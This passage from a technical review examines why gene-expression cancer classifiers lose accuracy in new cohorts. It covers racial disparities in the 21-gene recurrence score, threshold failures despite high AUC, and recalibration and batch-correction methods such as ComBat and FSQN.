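The largest studies of one classifier in different patient groups concern the 21-gene recurrence score, sold as Oncotype DX. The test uses PCR, a method that copies and counts chosen genes, to give a breast tumour a score from 0 to 100. Doctors use the score to decide whether a woman with early, oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer needs chemotherapy as well as hormone-blocking drugs. According to the National Cancer Institute, relatively few Black women took part in the studies that developed and validated the test.

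*Association of Race/Ethnicity and the 21-Gene Recurrence Score* (Hoskins, Danciu and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 86,033 American women who had taken the 21-gene test, including 6,719 Black and 64,069 White women. One company's laboratory tested all the tumours, which largely rules out differences in platform and laboratory, though individual hospitals removed and preserved the tissue.

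Black women were more likely than White women to have a score above 25 (17.7% against 13.7%). *Racial/ethnic differences in 21-gene recurrence score and survival* found a similar difference among 140,133 women. By itself, this is a difference in case mix, which a good test should detect. More worryingly, Black women were more likely to die than White women with similar scores. The table shows the ratio of Black women's death rate to White women's in three studies, adjusted for other factors, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

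| Study | Cause of death | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoskins and colleagues, no cancer in the lymph nodes | Breast cancer | 2.54 (1.44–4.50) | 1.64 (1.23–2.18) | 1.48 (1.10–1.98) |
| Women in Georgia | Breast cancer | 2.47 (1.22–4.99) | 1.56 (0.93–2.60) | 2.09 (1.00–4.37) |
| Kaiser Permanente | Any | 1.73 | Higher, not significant | Higher, not significant |

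The Georgia figures come from *Oncotype DX recurrence score implications for disparities in chemotherapy*, and the Kaiser figures come from *The Assessment of Race, the 21-Gene Recurrence Score, and Breast Cancer Outcomes* (Petrik, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026). The studies used slightly different cutoffs to group the scores.

The ratio is highest for low scores, but few women with low scores die of breast cancer. *Breast-cancer-specific mortality in patients treated based on the 21-gene assay* followed 38,568 women. Within five years, 0.4% of those with scores below 18 had died of breast cancer, as had 4.4% of those with scores of 31 or more. Applying the ratios of Hoskins and colleagues to these figures gives roughly 1% and 6.5% for Black women. The extra risk is about 0.6 percentage points at low scores and 2 points at high ones. The extra risk at low scores still matters because low scores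 lead doctors to leave out chemotherapy.

The score may well also rank Black women less accurately than White women, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the published p-value suggests. Hoskins and colleagues report a C-index of 0.656 for Black women (95% confidence interval 0.592 to 0.720) and 0.700 for White women (0.677 to 0.722), with a p-value of 0.002 for the difference. For two separate groups of women, these intervals imply a p-value of about 0.2.

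Neither the Georgia study nor the Kaiser study found a statistically significant interaction between race and score. Risk rose with score by a similar factor in both groups, but Black women had a higher risk at any given score. Such a test still ranks patients correctly within each group while underestimating the risk for Black women.

By contrast, the recent study *Prognostic consistency of oncotype DX® molecular assay across racial groups* found similar five-year survival, with and without recurrence, in 142 African American and 967 White women at one cancer centre in Ohio. However, 142 women is a small sample for this question. At the death rates in the 38,568 women, one or two of the 142 would die of breast cancer within five years, or about three if their risk were twice as high.

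### Biology, treatment or circumstances?

Several things could explain the gap. Tumours with the same score may differ in genes that the test doesn't measure. Black women may receive later or less effective treatment. They may also have more health problems, worse insurance or less money, all of which can shorten survival.

The gap remained after Hoskins and colleagues adjusted for age, tumour characteristics and treatment. But a cancer registry doesn't record whether a woman took her hormone-blocking tablets every day for five years. CancerNetwork's *Black women with node-negative breast cancer* reports that the researchers accepted that factors they had not adjusted for could have affected the results.

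Petrik and colleagues could narrow down the possible explanations a little, because all 2,577 of their patients belonged to one health system that provides both insurance and care. A slightly higher percentage of Black women than White women received hormone-blocking drugs (91.1% against 88.4%), so a failure to start treatment is unlikely to explain the gap there. After adjustment for other illnesses, type of insurance and neighbourhood deprivation, Black women overall still had a 49% higher death rate than White women.

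Recurrence showed no such gap. At scores up to 20 it was slightly lower in Black women, though not significantly. If the test were missing aggressive tumours in these women, more of their cancers should have come back. The models for death also adjusted for recurrence, so they mostly compare deaths that a recorded recurrence does not explain. The researchers did not know the causes of death either, so some of the excess may be unrelated to breast cancer. But Petrik and colleagues warn that the registries missed some recurrences, which could have hidden a real difference.

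All these studies recorded race, which is only a rough guide to genetic ancestry, so none can show that inherited biology is responsible. An editorial on the work of Hoskins and colleagues, quoted in ESMO's *Breast cancer recurrence score less accurate for Black women*, calls for studies that link tissue samples to detailed social and economic data. Such studies could compare women with similar tumours in different circumstances.

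What a doctor should do depends on the cause. If the tumours are more aggressive than their scores suggest, a lower cut-off for chemotherapy could save lives. If women are dying because they can't afford their tablets or because of heart disease, a lower cut-off would give them a toxic treatment that doesn't address the problem.

Studies of the benefit of chemotherapy disagree. HealthDay's *Race Can Affect Breast Cancer Test for Predicting Chemo Benefit* (2024) describes an analysis by Hsiao-Ching Huang and colleagues. Among women with scores of 26 or more, chemotherapy was associated with a 52% lower rate of death from breast cancer in Black women and a 20% lower rate in White women. At scores from 11 to 25, chemotherapy made no difference in any group. An exploratory analysis suggested that young Black women might benefit at lower scores than other women.

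*Racial differences in predictive value of the 21-gene recurrence score assay* found almost identical reductions in Black women (25%) and White women (27%) with scores above 25. The paper treats the result as a racial difference in the test's value because it was significant only for White women. But the data included 10,697 White women and only 1,282 Black women, so the estimate for Black women was far less precise. In both studies doctors and patients chose the treatment, so women who had chemotherapy may have differed from those who did not in ways that no adjustment removed.

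### When the genes predict something different

A change in the relationship between genes and outcome is harder to see in a hospital's records than rarer disease or a different mix of patients. Suppose relapse depends equally on genes A and B in the training study, but only on A in a new one. If the two genes vary independently and by the same amount, the scores of a classifier that learned the first relationship perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the true risk in the new study, even if the patients and their gene readings looked exactly the same.

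Treatment could cause such a change. Parmigiani's 2018 slides, *Validation and Replicability of Prediction Algorithms in Oncology*, list the treatments in the eight breast cancer studies that Bernau and colleagues compared. Patients had no drug treatment after surgery in four studies and only hormonal drugs in two. One study from California used chemotherapy and hormonal drugs, and one from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York used a combination of treatments.

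The Californian and New York studies are the outliers in that comparison, with C-indexes of about 0.5. Chemotherapy works best on cells that divide quickly, so genes involved in cell division might predict relapse well in untreated women and poorly in women who had chemotherapy. These two studies were also the smallest, so treatment is only one possible explanation.

Many researchers attribute drops in classifier performance across studies to batch effects and visible differences between patients. *Measuring the effect of inter-study variability* measured the combined effect of such differences by leaving whole studies out of a collection of 1,470 microarray samples, but we cannot tell from a combined figure which difference caused the drop.

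Zhang, Bernau and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of different sources of heterogeneity on loss of accuracy*, tried to separate the causes by simulation. They resampled patients from real collections of studies, so that the artificial patients had realistic gene readings, and used statistical models to generate the patients' outcomes. They then compared cross-validation with tests on other studies, while making the studies more alike in one respect at a time:

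- **Patients.** They balanced known clinical characteristics across the studies.
- **Gene covariance.** They reduced differences in how the genes vary together, which can come from batches, platforms or the share of tumour cells in a sample. Parmigiani's slides label this step "filtered genes".
- **The true model.** They used the same relationship between genes, clinical factors and outcome in every study.

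Parmigiani's slides also list combinations of these changes, including one with all of them at once.

Zhang and colleagues found that balancing patient characteristics or gene covariance between studies barely reduced the loss of accuracy, but giving the studies the same true relationship between the measurements and the outcome reduced it greatly. These results held for several diseases and for microarrays, RNA sequencing and studies of gut and other microbes. The researchers conclude that the most easily identified differences between studies may not be the main causes of the loss, and that unmeasured differences may matter more.

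This seriously challenges the idea that better batch correction would recover most of the lost accuracy. It also fits the breast cancer results, where adjusting for known characteristics left much of the gap between Black and White women unexplained.

But a difference in the "true model" can have causes other than biology. If one platform compresses the readings of gene A into half their normal range, each unit of the reading represents twice the usual change in expression, so a model fitted to that study will give A twice the weight. The simulation could then count a measurement error as a difference in the disease. Small studies also produce different models by chance, even when the underlying relationship is the same.

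Covariance also doesn't capture one of the most common batch effects, a fixed offset for each gene. Adding one unit to every patient's reading of gene A doesn't change how A varies with other genes. In a classifier that adds up weighted genes, this offset moves every patient's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order or the C-index, which Parmigiani's slides use to report the results. The simulation therefore suggests that batch effects explain little of the loss in ranking, but an offset can still put many patients on the wrong side of the threshold without changing their ranking.

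## Why can a classifier rank patients well and still misclassify them?

The further an offset moves patients' scores, the more patients it puts on the wrong side of the threshold. In bad cases, the classifier misclassifies most of one group even though it ranks patients almost perfectly.

### What an offset does to a score

A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, gives patient i the score

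s(i) = w(0) + w(1) × x(i, 1) + … + w(p) × x(i, p),

where x(i, j) is the patient's reading for gene j and w(j) is that gene's weight. Suppose a new laboratory's readings of gene j are too high by d(j). This offset can differ from gene to gene, but it is the same for every patient. The score becomes

s(i) + D, where D = w(1) × d(1) + … + w(p) × d(p).

D is the same for every patient, so it doesn't change the differences between patients' scores or the AUC. But a patient now tests positive if s(i) + D is above the threshold t. This is the same as s(i) being above t − D, so the laboratory is in effect using the wrong threshold.

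Suppose controls' scores average −2 and cases' scores average +2. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.

| Shift in every score | Average control | Average case | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2 | 0.998 | 98% | 98% |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 84% |
| +3 | 1 | 5 | 0.998 | Over 99.9% | 16% |
| −3 | −5 | −1 | 0.998 | 16% | Over 99.9% |

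After a shift of +3, the classifier calls 84 of every 100 controls positive, but its AUC is nearly perfect. A paper that reported only the AUC would not reveal these false positives.

The size of D depends on the classifier's weights as well as the laboratory. If every gene's measurement is one unit too high, the three-gene classifier's scores rise by 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The scores of a classifier whose weights add up to zero would not change. The scores of two classifiers for the same disease can therefore shift in opposite directions on the same samples.

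This algebra doesn't apply to random forests. Each tree splits patients by whether a gene's reading is above a fixed value, so an offset can send some patients down a different branch and leave others where they were, which may also change their ranking. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026), which reports applying a breast cancer subtype classifier trained on TCGA to SCAN-B, another collection of tumours, suggests this as one possible reason why tree models and linear models transfer differently.

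### Nine cohorts with locked thresholds

Angelakis (2026), in *REDE*, tested how well thresholds transfer in nine public microarray cohorts, three each for pancreatic, breast and lung cancer. The classifiers had to distinguish tumour from non-tumour tissue, nearly always from the same patients. For each cancer, Angelakis used one cohort to set the genes, weights and threshold, then applied the classifier unchanged to the other two, labelled validation and test.

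The classifiers were logistic regressions with a penalty that shrinks the weights. One version used every gene whose expression differed significantly between tumour and non-tumour tissue in the training cohort, and another used only the 19 genes with the strongest evidence. The threshold maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity in cross-validation.

| Cancer | Genes | New cohort | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
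|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 13,038 | Validation | 0.957 | 100% | 13% |
| Pancreatic | 13,038 | Test | 0.922 | 87% | 91% |
| Pancreatic | 19 | Validation | 0.875 | 92% | 56% |
| Pancreatic | 19 | Test | 0.897 | 7% | 100% |
| Breast | 5,796 | Validation | 0.723 | 91% | 35% |
| Breast | 5,796 | Test | 0.989 | 100% | 0% |
| Breast | 19 | Validation | 0.850 | 74% | 86% |
| Breast | 19 | Test | 0.989 | 76% | 96% |
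| Lung | 6,394 | Validation | 1.000 | 41% | 100% |
| Lung | 6,394 | Test | 0.997 | 74% | 100% |
| Lung | 19 | Validation | 0.999 | 100% | 9% |
| Lung | 19 | Test | 0.996 | 96% | 100% |

The large breast cancer classifier classified all 50 test samples as tumours, although 25 were not. Its AUC of 0.989 means that it ranked only 7 of the 625 pairs of a tumour and a non-tumour sample in the wrong order. With so few pairs in the wrong order, some threshold would have misclassified at most three of the 50 samples.

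In the lung validation cohort, the type of error depended heavily on which genes the classifier used. The 19-gene classifier misclassified 40 of the 44 non-tumour samples as tumours, while the 6,394-gene classifier missed 26 of the 44 tumours. Both ranked the samples almost perfectly, but their thresholds were off in opposite directions, so moving both the same way would have made one classifier worse.

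Angelakis also built classifiers from genes that were significant in both halves of a randomly split training cohort. These too ranked patients well but misclassified many of them. In the breast test cohort, the classifier with 4,511 such genes had an AUC of 0.994 but a specificity of zero. In the pancreatic test cohort, the classifier with the 19 strongest of these genes had an AUC of 0.869 but a sensitivity of 20%. Single genes had the same problem. For example, COL10A1 had an AUC of 0.882 in the pancreatic cohort but detected no tumours at its locked threshold.

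The cohorts are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance can't explain the worst results. None of the 25 non-tumour samples was classified correctly, so the 95% confidence interval for specificity has an upper limit of only about 14%.

The large breast classifier also ranked samples much less well in the validation cohort (AUC 0.723) than in the test cohort (AUC 0.989). An offset shared by all the samples can't cause that drop, so the threshold doesn't explain every failure.

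### Unstable gene lists

The genes that differed between tumour and non-tumour tissue varied greatly across cohorts. By the same statistical rule, 75% of genes differed in the breast training cohort of 148 patients and 22% in the validation cohort of 43. Much of this variation may reflect sample size, since smaller differences are detectable in a larger cohort. The highest-ranked genes also varied. None of the top 25 genes in the pancreatic training cohort was in the top 25 of either other cohort. For lung cancer, the overlap was 20% and 28%.

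The direction of the differences was much more consistent. Of the genes that were significant in two cohorts, 86% to 99% changed in the same direction in both. Between 16% and 40% of the training cohort's significant genes were also significant in the same direction in both other cohorts. Among genes with at least a twofold difference, the figure was 50% to 84%. Groups of genes with a shared function, such as cell division, replicated in 52% to 89% of cases.

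Keeping only the genes that were significant in both halves of the training cohort raised the share confirmed elsewhere by 4 to 11 percentage points, but taking the same number of top-ranked genes from the whole cohort raised it by about as much.

A classifier can perform well even when its gene list is unstable. The pancreatic cohorts shared none of their top 25 genes with the training cohort, yet the 19-gene classifier had AUCs of 0.875 and 0.897. The expression of many genes rises and falls together in a tumour, so different selections of genes can carry similar information. The instability is a bigger problem for researchers who choose one gene from the top of a list to study as a possible cause or drug target.

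### Would ordinary harmonisation have prevented this?

The design of Angelakis's study made threshold failures likely. It used the values the original researchers had submitted, log-transformed them where necessary, and applied no scaling or batch correction across cohorts. The median reading was 7.64 in the lung training cohort, 5.90 in the validation cohort and 7.86 in the test cohort. The pancreatic training and validation cohorts used the same type of chip, but their medians were 5.90 and 5.00, probably in part because the original researchers had processed the data differently. Processing the raw files with the same software would have removed that part of the difference.

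A simple further step is mean-centring, which subtracts each gene's average in a cohort from every sample in it. This would probably have worked well here, because tumours made up half of the samples in eight of the nine cohorts, but the mix can be very different in a clinic. In the earlier example with a shift of +3, half the training samples were cases and the average training score was 0. If only 10% of the new patients are cases, the average score across all the new patients is 1.4. Mean-centring then subtracts 1.4 from each score instead of the full 3, and specificity recovers only to about 66%.

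Results on real data are also mixed. Gradin, Lindstedt and Johansson (2019), in *Batch adjustment by reference alignment (BARA)*, trained classifiers to predict sex in each of 25 datasets and tested them on the other 24. All the datasets used the same type of Affymetrix chip, and the researchers processed all the raw files the same way. Even so, support vector machines had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of only 0.43. It rose to 0.60 with mean-centring, 0.59 with standardising and 0.57 with ComBat. The researchers' own method, BARA, which aligns new data using three reference samples, reached 0.78.

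Random forests started at 0.76 and fell to between 0.60 and 0.66 with the same three common methods. They may have had less need for correction because a few genes, such as XIST, differ so much between the sexes that a moderate offset doesn't push a sample across a tree's cut-off. The team did not report AUCs, so it is unclear how many errors came from misplaced thresholds.

In *A comparison of batch effect removal methods for enhancement of prediction performance* (2010), Luo and colleagues used MAQC-II data to test several methods for removing batch effects. *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* reports that these methods outperformed no adjustment 75% to 89% of the time. In *Embracing noise to improve cross-batch prediction accuracy* (2012), Koh and Wong point out that accuracy fell in up to 20% of cases, and that the methods needed large samples in both the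 training and the test batch.

Ordinary harmonisation would therefore probably have prevented many, but not all, of the failures in the nine cohorts. A researcher with a whole cohort could expect better results than Angelakis found, but a hospital that fed its own processed readings into a published classifier one patient at a time might not.

### A similar failure in oral cancer

Naveed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets*, combined four tissue datasets containing a total of 340 oral cancers and 59 controls. They trained a logistic regression on 30 microRNAs, short RNA molecules that help control gene activity. Its cross-validated AUC was 0.96. They then tested on each dataset in turn after training on the other three, with a classification threshold of 0.5.

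| Dataset left out | Cancers | Controls | AUC | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | 285 | 30 | 0.81 | 15% | 23% |
| GSE28100 | 17 | 3 | 0.88 | 59% | 65% |
| GSE98463 | 8 | 8 | 0.86 | 88% | 69% |
| GSE168227 | 30 | 18 | 0.54 | 70% | 52% |

In the TCGA data, the classifier found 43 of the 285 cancers and wrongly flagged none of the 30 controls. Naveed and colleagues conclude that the classifier still ranked patients partly correctly, but its threshold no longer worked. They had normalised each dataset separately and applied no batch correction, so an offset in expression values between datasets is a plausible cause of the threshold's failure. Excluding TCGA from training also left only 84 samples, which could have weakened the ranking.

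A better threshold would have helped only to a limited extent. If the scores of cancers and controls follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 74% each. The classifier did worse on GSE168227, even though its sensitivity there was much higher. It also called 14 of the 18 controls positive, and its AUC was close to chance, so no threshold would have made it useful on this dataset.

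### How recalibration works

Recalibration uses local patients with known diagnoses to adjust a classifier's output, while keeping the relative weights of its genes. The simplest version moves only the threshold. This can correct the calls, but any predicted probabilities stay wrong. To correct those as well, a statistician fits a logistic regression with the old score as its only input:

new score = a + b × old score.

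*Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes two ways to do this. The first changes only the intercept a, which moves every score by a and leaves the slope b at 1. The second also estimates b, which stretches or squeezes the scores.

The table shows the corrections for three laboratory effects that apply to every patient, using the example of the three-gene classifier and the patient with an original score of 1 and a cancer probability of 0.73.

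| What changed | Score before correction | a | b | Corrected score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gene reads one unit lower | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Gene A alone reads one unit lower | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| All readings move halfway towards 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |

Recalibration corrects the second change too, which standardising one patient's row could not. It depends only on how far the scores have moved, so there is no need to identify the gene that moved them. The fitted intercept also adjusts for any difference in how common the disease is, so the local patients used to fit it should have the same mix of cases and controls as the people who will take the test.

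None of this changes the AUC as long as b is positive, because the patients stay in the same order.

### How many local patients does it take?

A laboratory can sometimes correct a large shift using few patients. In the example with averages of −2 and +2, suppose it tests 25 cases and 25 controls and compares their average scores with those in the training data. Its estimate of the shift will usually be within about 0.3 of the true value. Correcting by that estimate would raise specificity from 16% to about 96% or higher, with sensitivity in the same range. The two groups' scores are so far apart that a small error in the threshold misclassifies few additional patients.

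Checking the result takes more patients. By a formula that Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) give in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 people with the disease. A clinic where 5% of patients have it would need to test about 2,800 people. Whittle and colleagues also warn that a threshold chosen purely by statistics varies from one sample to the next, and recommend using thresholds only when there is a clinical, economic or biological reason for them. For instance, a rule that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity does not account for whether a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

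Accurate probabilities need even larger samples. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model for predicting which COVID-19 patients would get worse in hospital. With 100 patients per test, the observed risk among people with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from about 0% to 30%. They calculate that estimating the calibration slope precisely would take 949 patients, 408 of whom get worse, whereas the largest dataset in CuMiDa has 357 samples. Their calculation was for evaluating a model, but a hospital that recalibrates one has to estimate the same slope.

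Weaker models can need far more patients to calibrate. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied a score that predicts unplanned readmission at three hospitals in Tennessee, where its AUC was between 0.56 and 0.68. The score doesn't use gene expression, but the statistical problem is the same.

| Hospital | Patients needed | Patients available |
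|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| First satellite hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second satellite hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

When the satellite hospitals recalibrated with the patients they had, calibration moved closer to ideal but varied more. Pooling the three hospitals' data did not help much, because the academic centre supplied 88% to 97% of the patients and the result mostly suited that hospital. Recalibration probably needs so many patients because a weak model gives most of them similar predictions, which makes the calibration slope hard to estimate. A gene-expression test that separates its groups well should need fewer patients, but one that predicts survival may have the same problem.

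### When recalibration is the wrong repair

Recalibration can't restore a classifier's ability to rank patients. In GSE168227, cancers scored higher than controls in only 54% of pairs, and adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change that. Recalibration couldn't fix the platelet test for breast cancer either, which had an AUC of 0.55 in new patients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains that adjusting the intercept and slope is hard to do successfully when the predictors have different effects in the new patients. Researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of individual predictors. *Learning from drops*, on cancer tests that use blood and other body fluids, similarly suggests recalibration when discrimination is preserved.

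The ranking can also look worse than it is when samples come from many laboratories. Suppose each patient's sample in the worked example comes from a different laboratory, and the shifts vary with a standard deviation of 3. The AUC across all patients falls from 0.998 to 0.81, and no single intercept can restore it. A laboratory that tests many patients can fit its own intercept if enough of them have known diagnoses.

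Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to recalibrating a model before anyone knows why it is miscalibrated. They imagine that hospital B tests hospital A's cancer model and finds it miscalibrated because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's grading, the original model will soon be better than a recalibrated one, even for hospital B. In a real example they give, a prostate cancer model underestimated risk, probably in part because doctors had switched from six tissue samples per biopsy to 12. Every hospital that made the switch can use that explanation, but a new intercept helps only where someone has fitted it.

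However, finding the cause takes expertise and good records, which Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge are not always available, and the hospital must treat patients in the meantime. The argument still applies strongly to gene-expression tests because many laboratory effects are temporary. If a laboratory adjusts its threshold for one lot of enzyme, the threshold may be wrong again when the next lot arrives.

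## Can batch correction make new data fit an old classifier?

Unlike recalibration, batch correction adjusts each gene's readings before the classifier uses them, and it usually doesn't require the new patients' diagnoses. It can work very well when the new patients resemble the training patients. If the two groups differ, it removes real differences between patients along with the technical ones, and the classifier may do worse than on uncorrected data.

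### How ComBat works

The most popular method is ComBat, which dates from 2007. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, give its model for the reading of gene g in sample j of batch i:

Y(i, j, g) = α(g) + X(i, j) × β(g) + γ(i, g) + δ(i, g) × ε(i, j, g)

Here α is the gene's overall level, and Xβ is an optional term for known characteristics of the sample, such as the diagnosis. The batch shifts the gene's readings by γ (location) and multiplies their ordinary variation, ε, by δ (scale). The standard deviation of ε is σ(g).

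Ni, Liu and Qin (2022), in *BatMan*, go through the calculation:

1. Standardise each reading by subtracting α and Xβ and dividing by σ. Call the result Z.
2. For each gene in each batch, calculate the mean and variance of Z. These are rough estimates of the shift and of the squared scale.
3. Shrink the estimates. ComBat assumes that the shifts of all the genes in a batch follow a bell curve, and that the squared scales follow a skewed curve called an inverse gamma distribution. It fits both curves to the data and pulls each gene's estimates towards what is typical for the batch.
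4. Calculate the adjusted reading, σ/δ* × (Z − γ*) + α + Xβ, where γ* and δ* are the shrunken estimates.

Shrinkage matters most in small batches, where a few unusual patients can move a gene's average. Suppose a gene has an overall level of 6 and a σ of 2, and its five readings in a new batch average 9, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Across all genes, the batch's shifts average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.2, and the batch doesn't change this gene's spread (δ = 1). The gene's estimate gets a weight of 5 × 0.2 / (5 × 0.2 + 1), or one half, so the shrunken shift is 1, halfway between 1.5 and 0.5. A patient's reading of 10 has a Z of 2 and becomes 2 × (2 − 1) + 6 = 8. If the batch had 45 samples with the same average, the weight would be 0.9, the shift 1.4 and the adjusted reading 7.2.

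### Holding the training data fixed

Ordinary ComBat moves every batch towards a common average, including the training data. If a gene averages 6 in the training set and 9 in an equally large new batch, both end up near 7.5, but the old classifier's weights and threshold were fitted to data that averaged 6. Adding a third batch would shift all the data again. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues point out that these shifts can change which genes pass the statistical test for inclusion in the classifier.

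They solve this by making the training set a reference batch. The training set alone then determines α and σ, while γ and δ describe how the new batch differs from it. In the example, the new batch moves down by about 3 and the training set stays at 6, so the classifier can remain locked. The laboratory can correct each later batch separately without changing any earlier result. In the same paper, they offer a version that corrects only the shift, for batches whose spread differs for biological reasons, such as when one contains uniform cell lines and another contains patient samples.

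ComBat's Xβ term can protect the difference between cases and controls, but only if the user enters each sample's diagnosis, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict for new patients. Without the diagnoses, ComBat, like mean-centring, can remove real differences in expression that arise because the new clinic has a smaller proportion of cases. ComBat also needs a batch of samples to estimate its correction, so it can't correct a single biopsy.

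### Matching RNA-seq to microarrays

Microarray and RNA-seq readings have differently shaped distributions. *Cross-platform normalization of microarray and RNA-seq data for machine learning applications* reports that log-transforming the RNA-seq values is not enough to give consistent predictions. Several methods therefore adjust the distribution of the new data to match that of the training data.

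Quantile normalisation to a target adjusts one sample at a time. In the three-gene example at the start, the normalised training samples all contained the values 4, 8 and 16. If a new patient's RNA-seq values are 50 for gene A, 900 for B and 200 for C, they become 4, 16 and 8. The order of the genes stays the same, so the method can't correct a gene whose rank is too low on the new platform.

Training distribution matching (TDM) keeps more of the original spacing between values. Suppose the microarray readings run from 4 to 14 and the middle half lies between 6 and 8, a width of 2. The top reading is then three widths above the middle half, and the bottom reading is one width below it. If the middle half of the RNA-seq values lies between 600 and 1,000, a width of 400, TDM sets its limits one width below and three widths above, at 200 and 2,200. It moves any value outside these limits to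 the nearest one, then rescales the range linearly to run from 4 to 14. A value of 1,200, halfway between the limits, becomes 9.

Feature-specific quantile normalisation (FSQN) adjusts each gene separately so that its distribution across the new patients matches its distribution in the training data. Suppose gene A has readings of 1 and 2 in two training controls and 5 and 6 in two training cases. Four new patients with readings of 11, 12, 13 and 14 would get 1, 2, 5 and 6. This can correct almost any gene-specific error that preserves the order of the patients. But if all four new patients are healthy, two of them would now have the same readings as the training cases.

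A simpler method shifts and scales each gene's values in the new data so that their mean and standard deviation match those in the training set. It gives the same result as reference-batch ComBat without shrinkage or the covariate term (Xβ).

### Results when the patients are alike

In *Feature-specific quantile normalization and feature-specific mean–variance normalization*, Skubleny, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tested the two gene-by-gene methods on 431 breast tumours and 187 colon tumours that TCGA had measured with both Agilent microarrays and RNA-seq. They trained subtype classifiers on one platform and tested them on the other. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy (the share of tumours classified correctly, averaged across subtypes) compared with testing on the training platform.

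| Treatment of the test data | Breast | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | −34.7 points | −34.9 points |
| FSQN | +0.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Matching mean and standard deviation | 0.0 points | −1.3 points |

Both methods recovered nearly all the lost accuracy and worked in both directions. With fewer genes, accuracy began to fall only at about 50 and was about five points lower with ten.

These conditions were close to ideal, though. The same patients supplied the data for both platforms, and Skubleny and colleagues kept the subtype proportions equal in the training and test portions, so forcing a gene to have the same distribution in both did no harm. Both methods also need every gene to be present on both platforms.

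Foltz, Greene and Taroni (2023), in *Cross-platform normalization enables machine learning model training on microarray and RNA-seq data*, tested whether microarray and RNA-seq data can be combined in one training set. They used 520 breast tumours and 150 glioblastomas, an aggressive brain cancer, again with both kinds of data for each tumour. They set aside a third of the patients for testing. They then replaced the remaining patients' microarray samples with RNA-seq samples from the same patients, 10% at a time, so that only the platform changed. They trained three types of classifier on each mixture and repeated the experiment ten times.

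Classifiers predicted subtypes well on both microarray and RNA-seq data after quantile normalisation, TDM or a method that converts each gene's ranks to a normal distribution, as long as RNA-seq made up 10% to 90% of the training data. Log transformation alone was among the worst options. Standardising each gene gave the most variable results, because the mean and standard deviation depended on which patients were in each platform's part of the training data.

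Quantile normalisation did poorly when the training set came entirely from one platform, as it does for an old microarray classifier. Foltz and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the lack of a reference distribution. However, in earlier work the team had found that all three methods did well with training data only from microarrays and test data from RNA-seq, so the evidence conflicts. The choice of method mattered less for harder tasks. Most methods did about equally well at predicting mutations in the gene TP53. For PIK3CA mutations in glioblastoma, none gave much improvement over a model trained on shuffled labels.

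In a newer benchmark, *Normalization and Selecting Non-Differentially Expressed Genes Improve Machine Learning Modelling*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2025) report large gains from choosing the reference genes carefully. They used the TCGA breast tumours but tested only on patients outside the training set. They based quantile normalisation on genes whose expression hardly differs between subtypes, assuming that any change in those genes is technical. The table shows the kappa statistic, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

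| Data | Microarray to RNA-seq | RNA-seq to microarray |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Best ordinary normalisation | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Quantile normalisation with stable genes | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The real gains are probably smaller, because Deng and colleagues chose the best of many combinations of gene cut-offs, normalisation methods and classifiers by their results on the test data. By their description, they also selected genes before splitting the patients into training and test sets, so the test patients' subtypes may have influenced which genes they chose.

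Simple methods can be enough. *A Ten-Gene Transcriptomic Biomarker Panel for Glioma Classification and Prognosis*, from 2026, applied a signature trained on Affymetrix data to RNA-seq data from 1,018 Chinese patients in two cohorts, after standardising each gene within each cohort. The AUCs were 0.838 and 0.836, compared with 0.831 on held-out microarray samples. These AUCs are good evidence that the signature's ranking of patients transferred, but not that its threshold did.

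### When correction makes predictions worse

Van, Alvarez and colleagues ran a harder test in *A comparison of RNA-Seq data preprocessing pipelines for transcriptomic predictions* (2024), in which the test patients differed from the training patients. They trained a support vector machine on 6,295 TCGA samples to recognise which of 14 tissues a sample came from. One test set was GTEx, a collection of 3,340 healthy tissue samples. The other combined 876 samples from several studies in the ICGC and GEO archives. All the data were RNA-seq.

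The team tried 16 combinations of normalisation, batch correction and scaling. For batch correction they mainly used limma, which estimates each gene's shift without shrinkage. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value for each tissue and run from 0 to 1.

| Preprocessing | GTEx | ICGC and GEO |
|---|---|---|
| None (log values) | 0.71 | 0.80 |
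| Quantile normalisation to the training data | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| FSQN | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Batch correction | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Quantile normalisation, batch correction and scaling | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| FSQN and batch correction | 0.73 | 0.22 |

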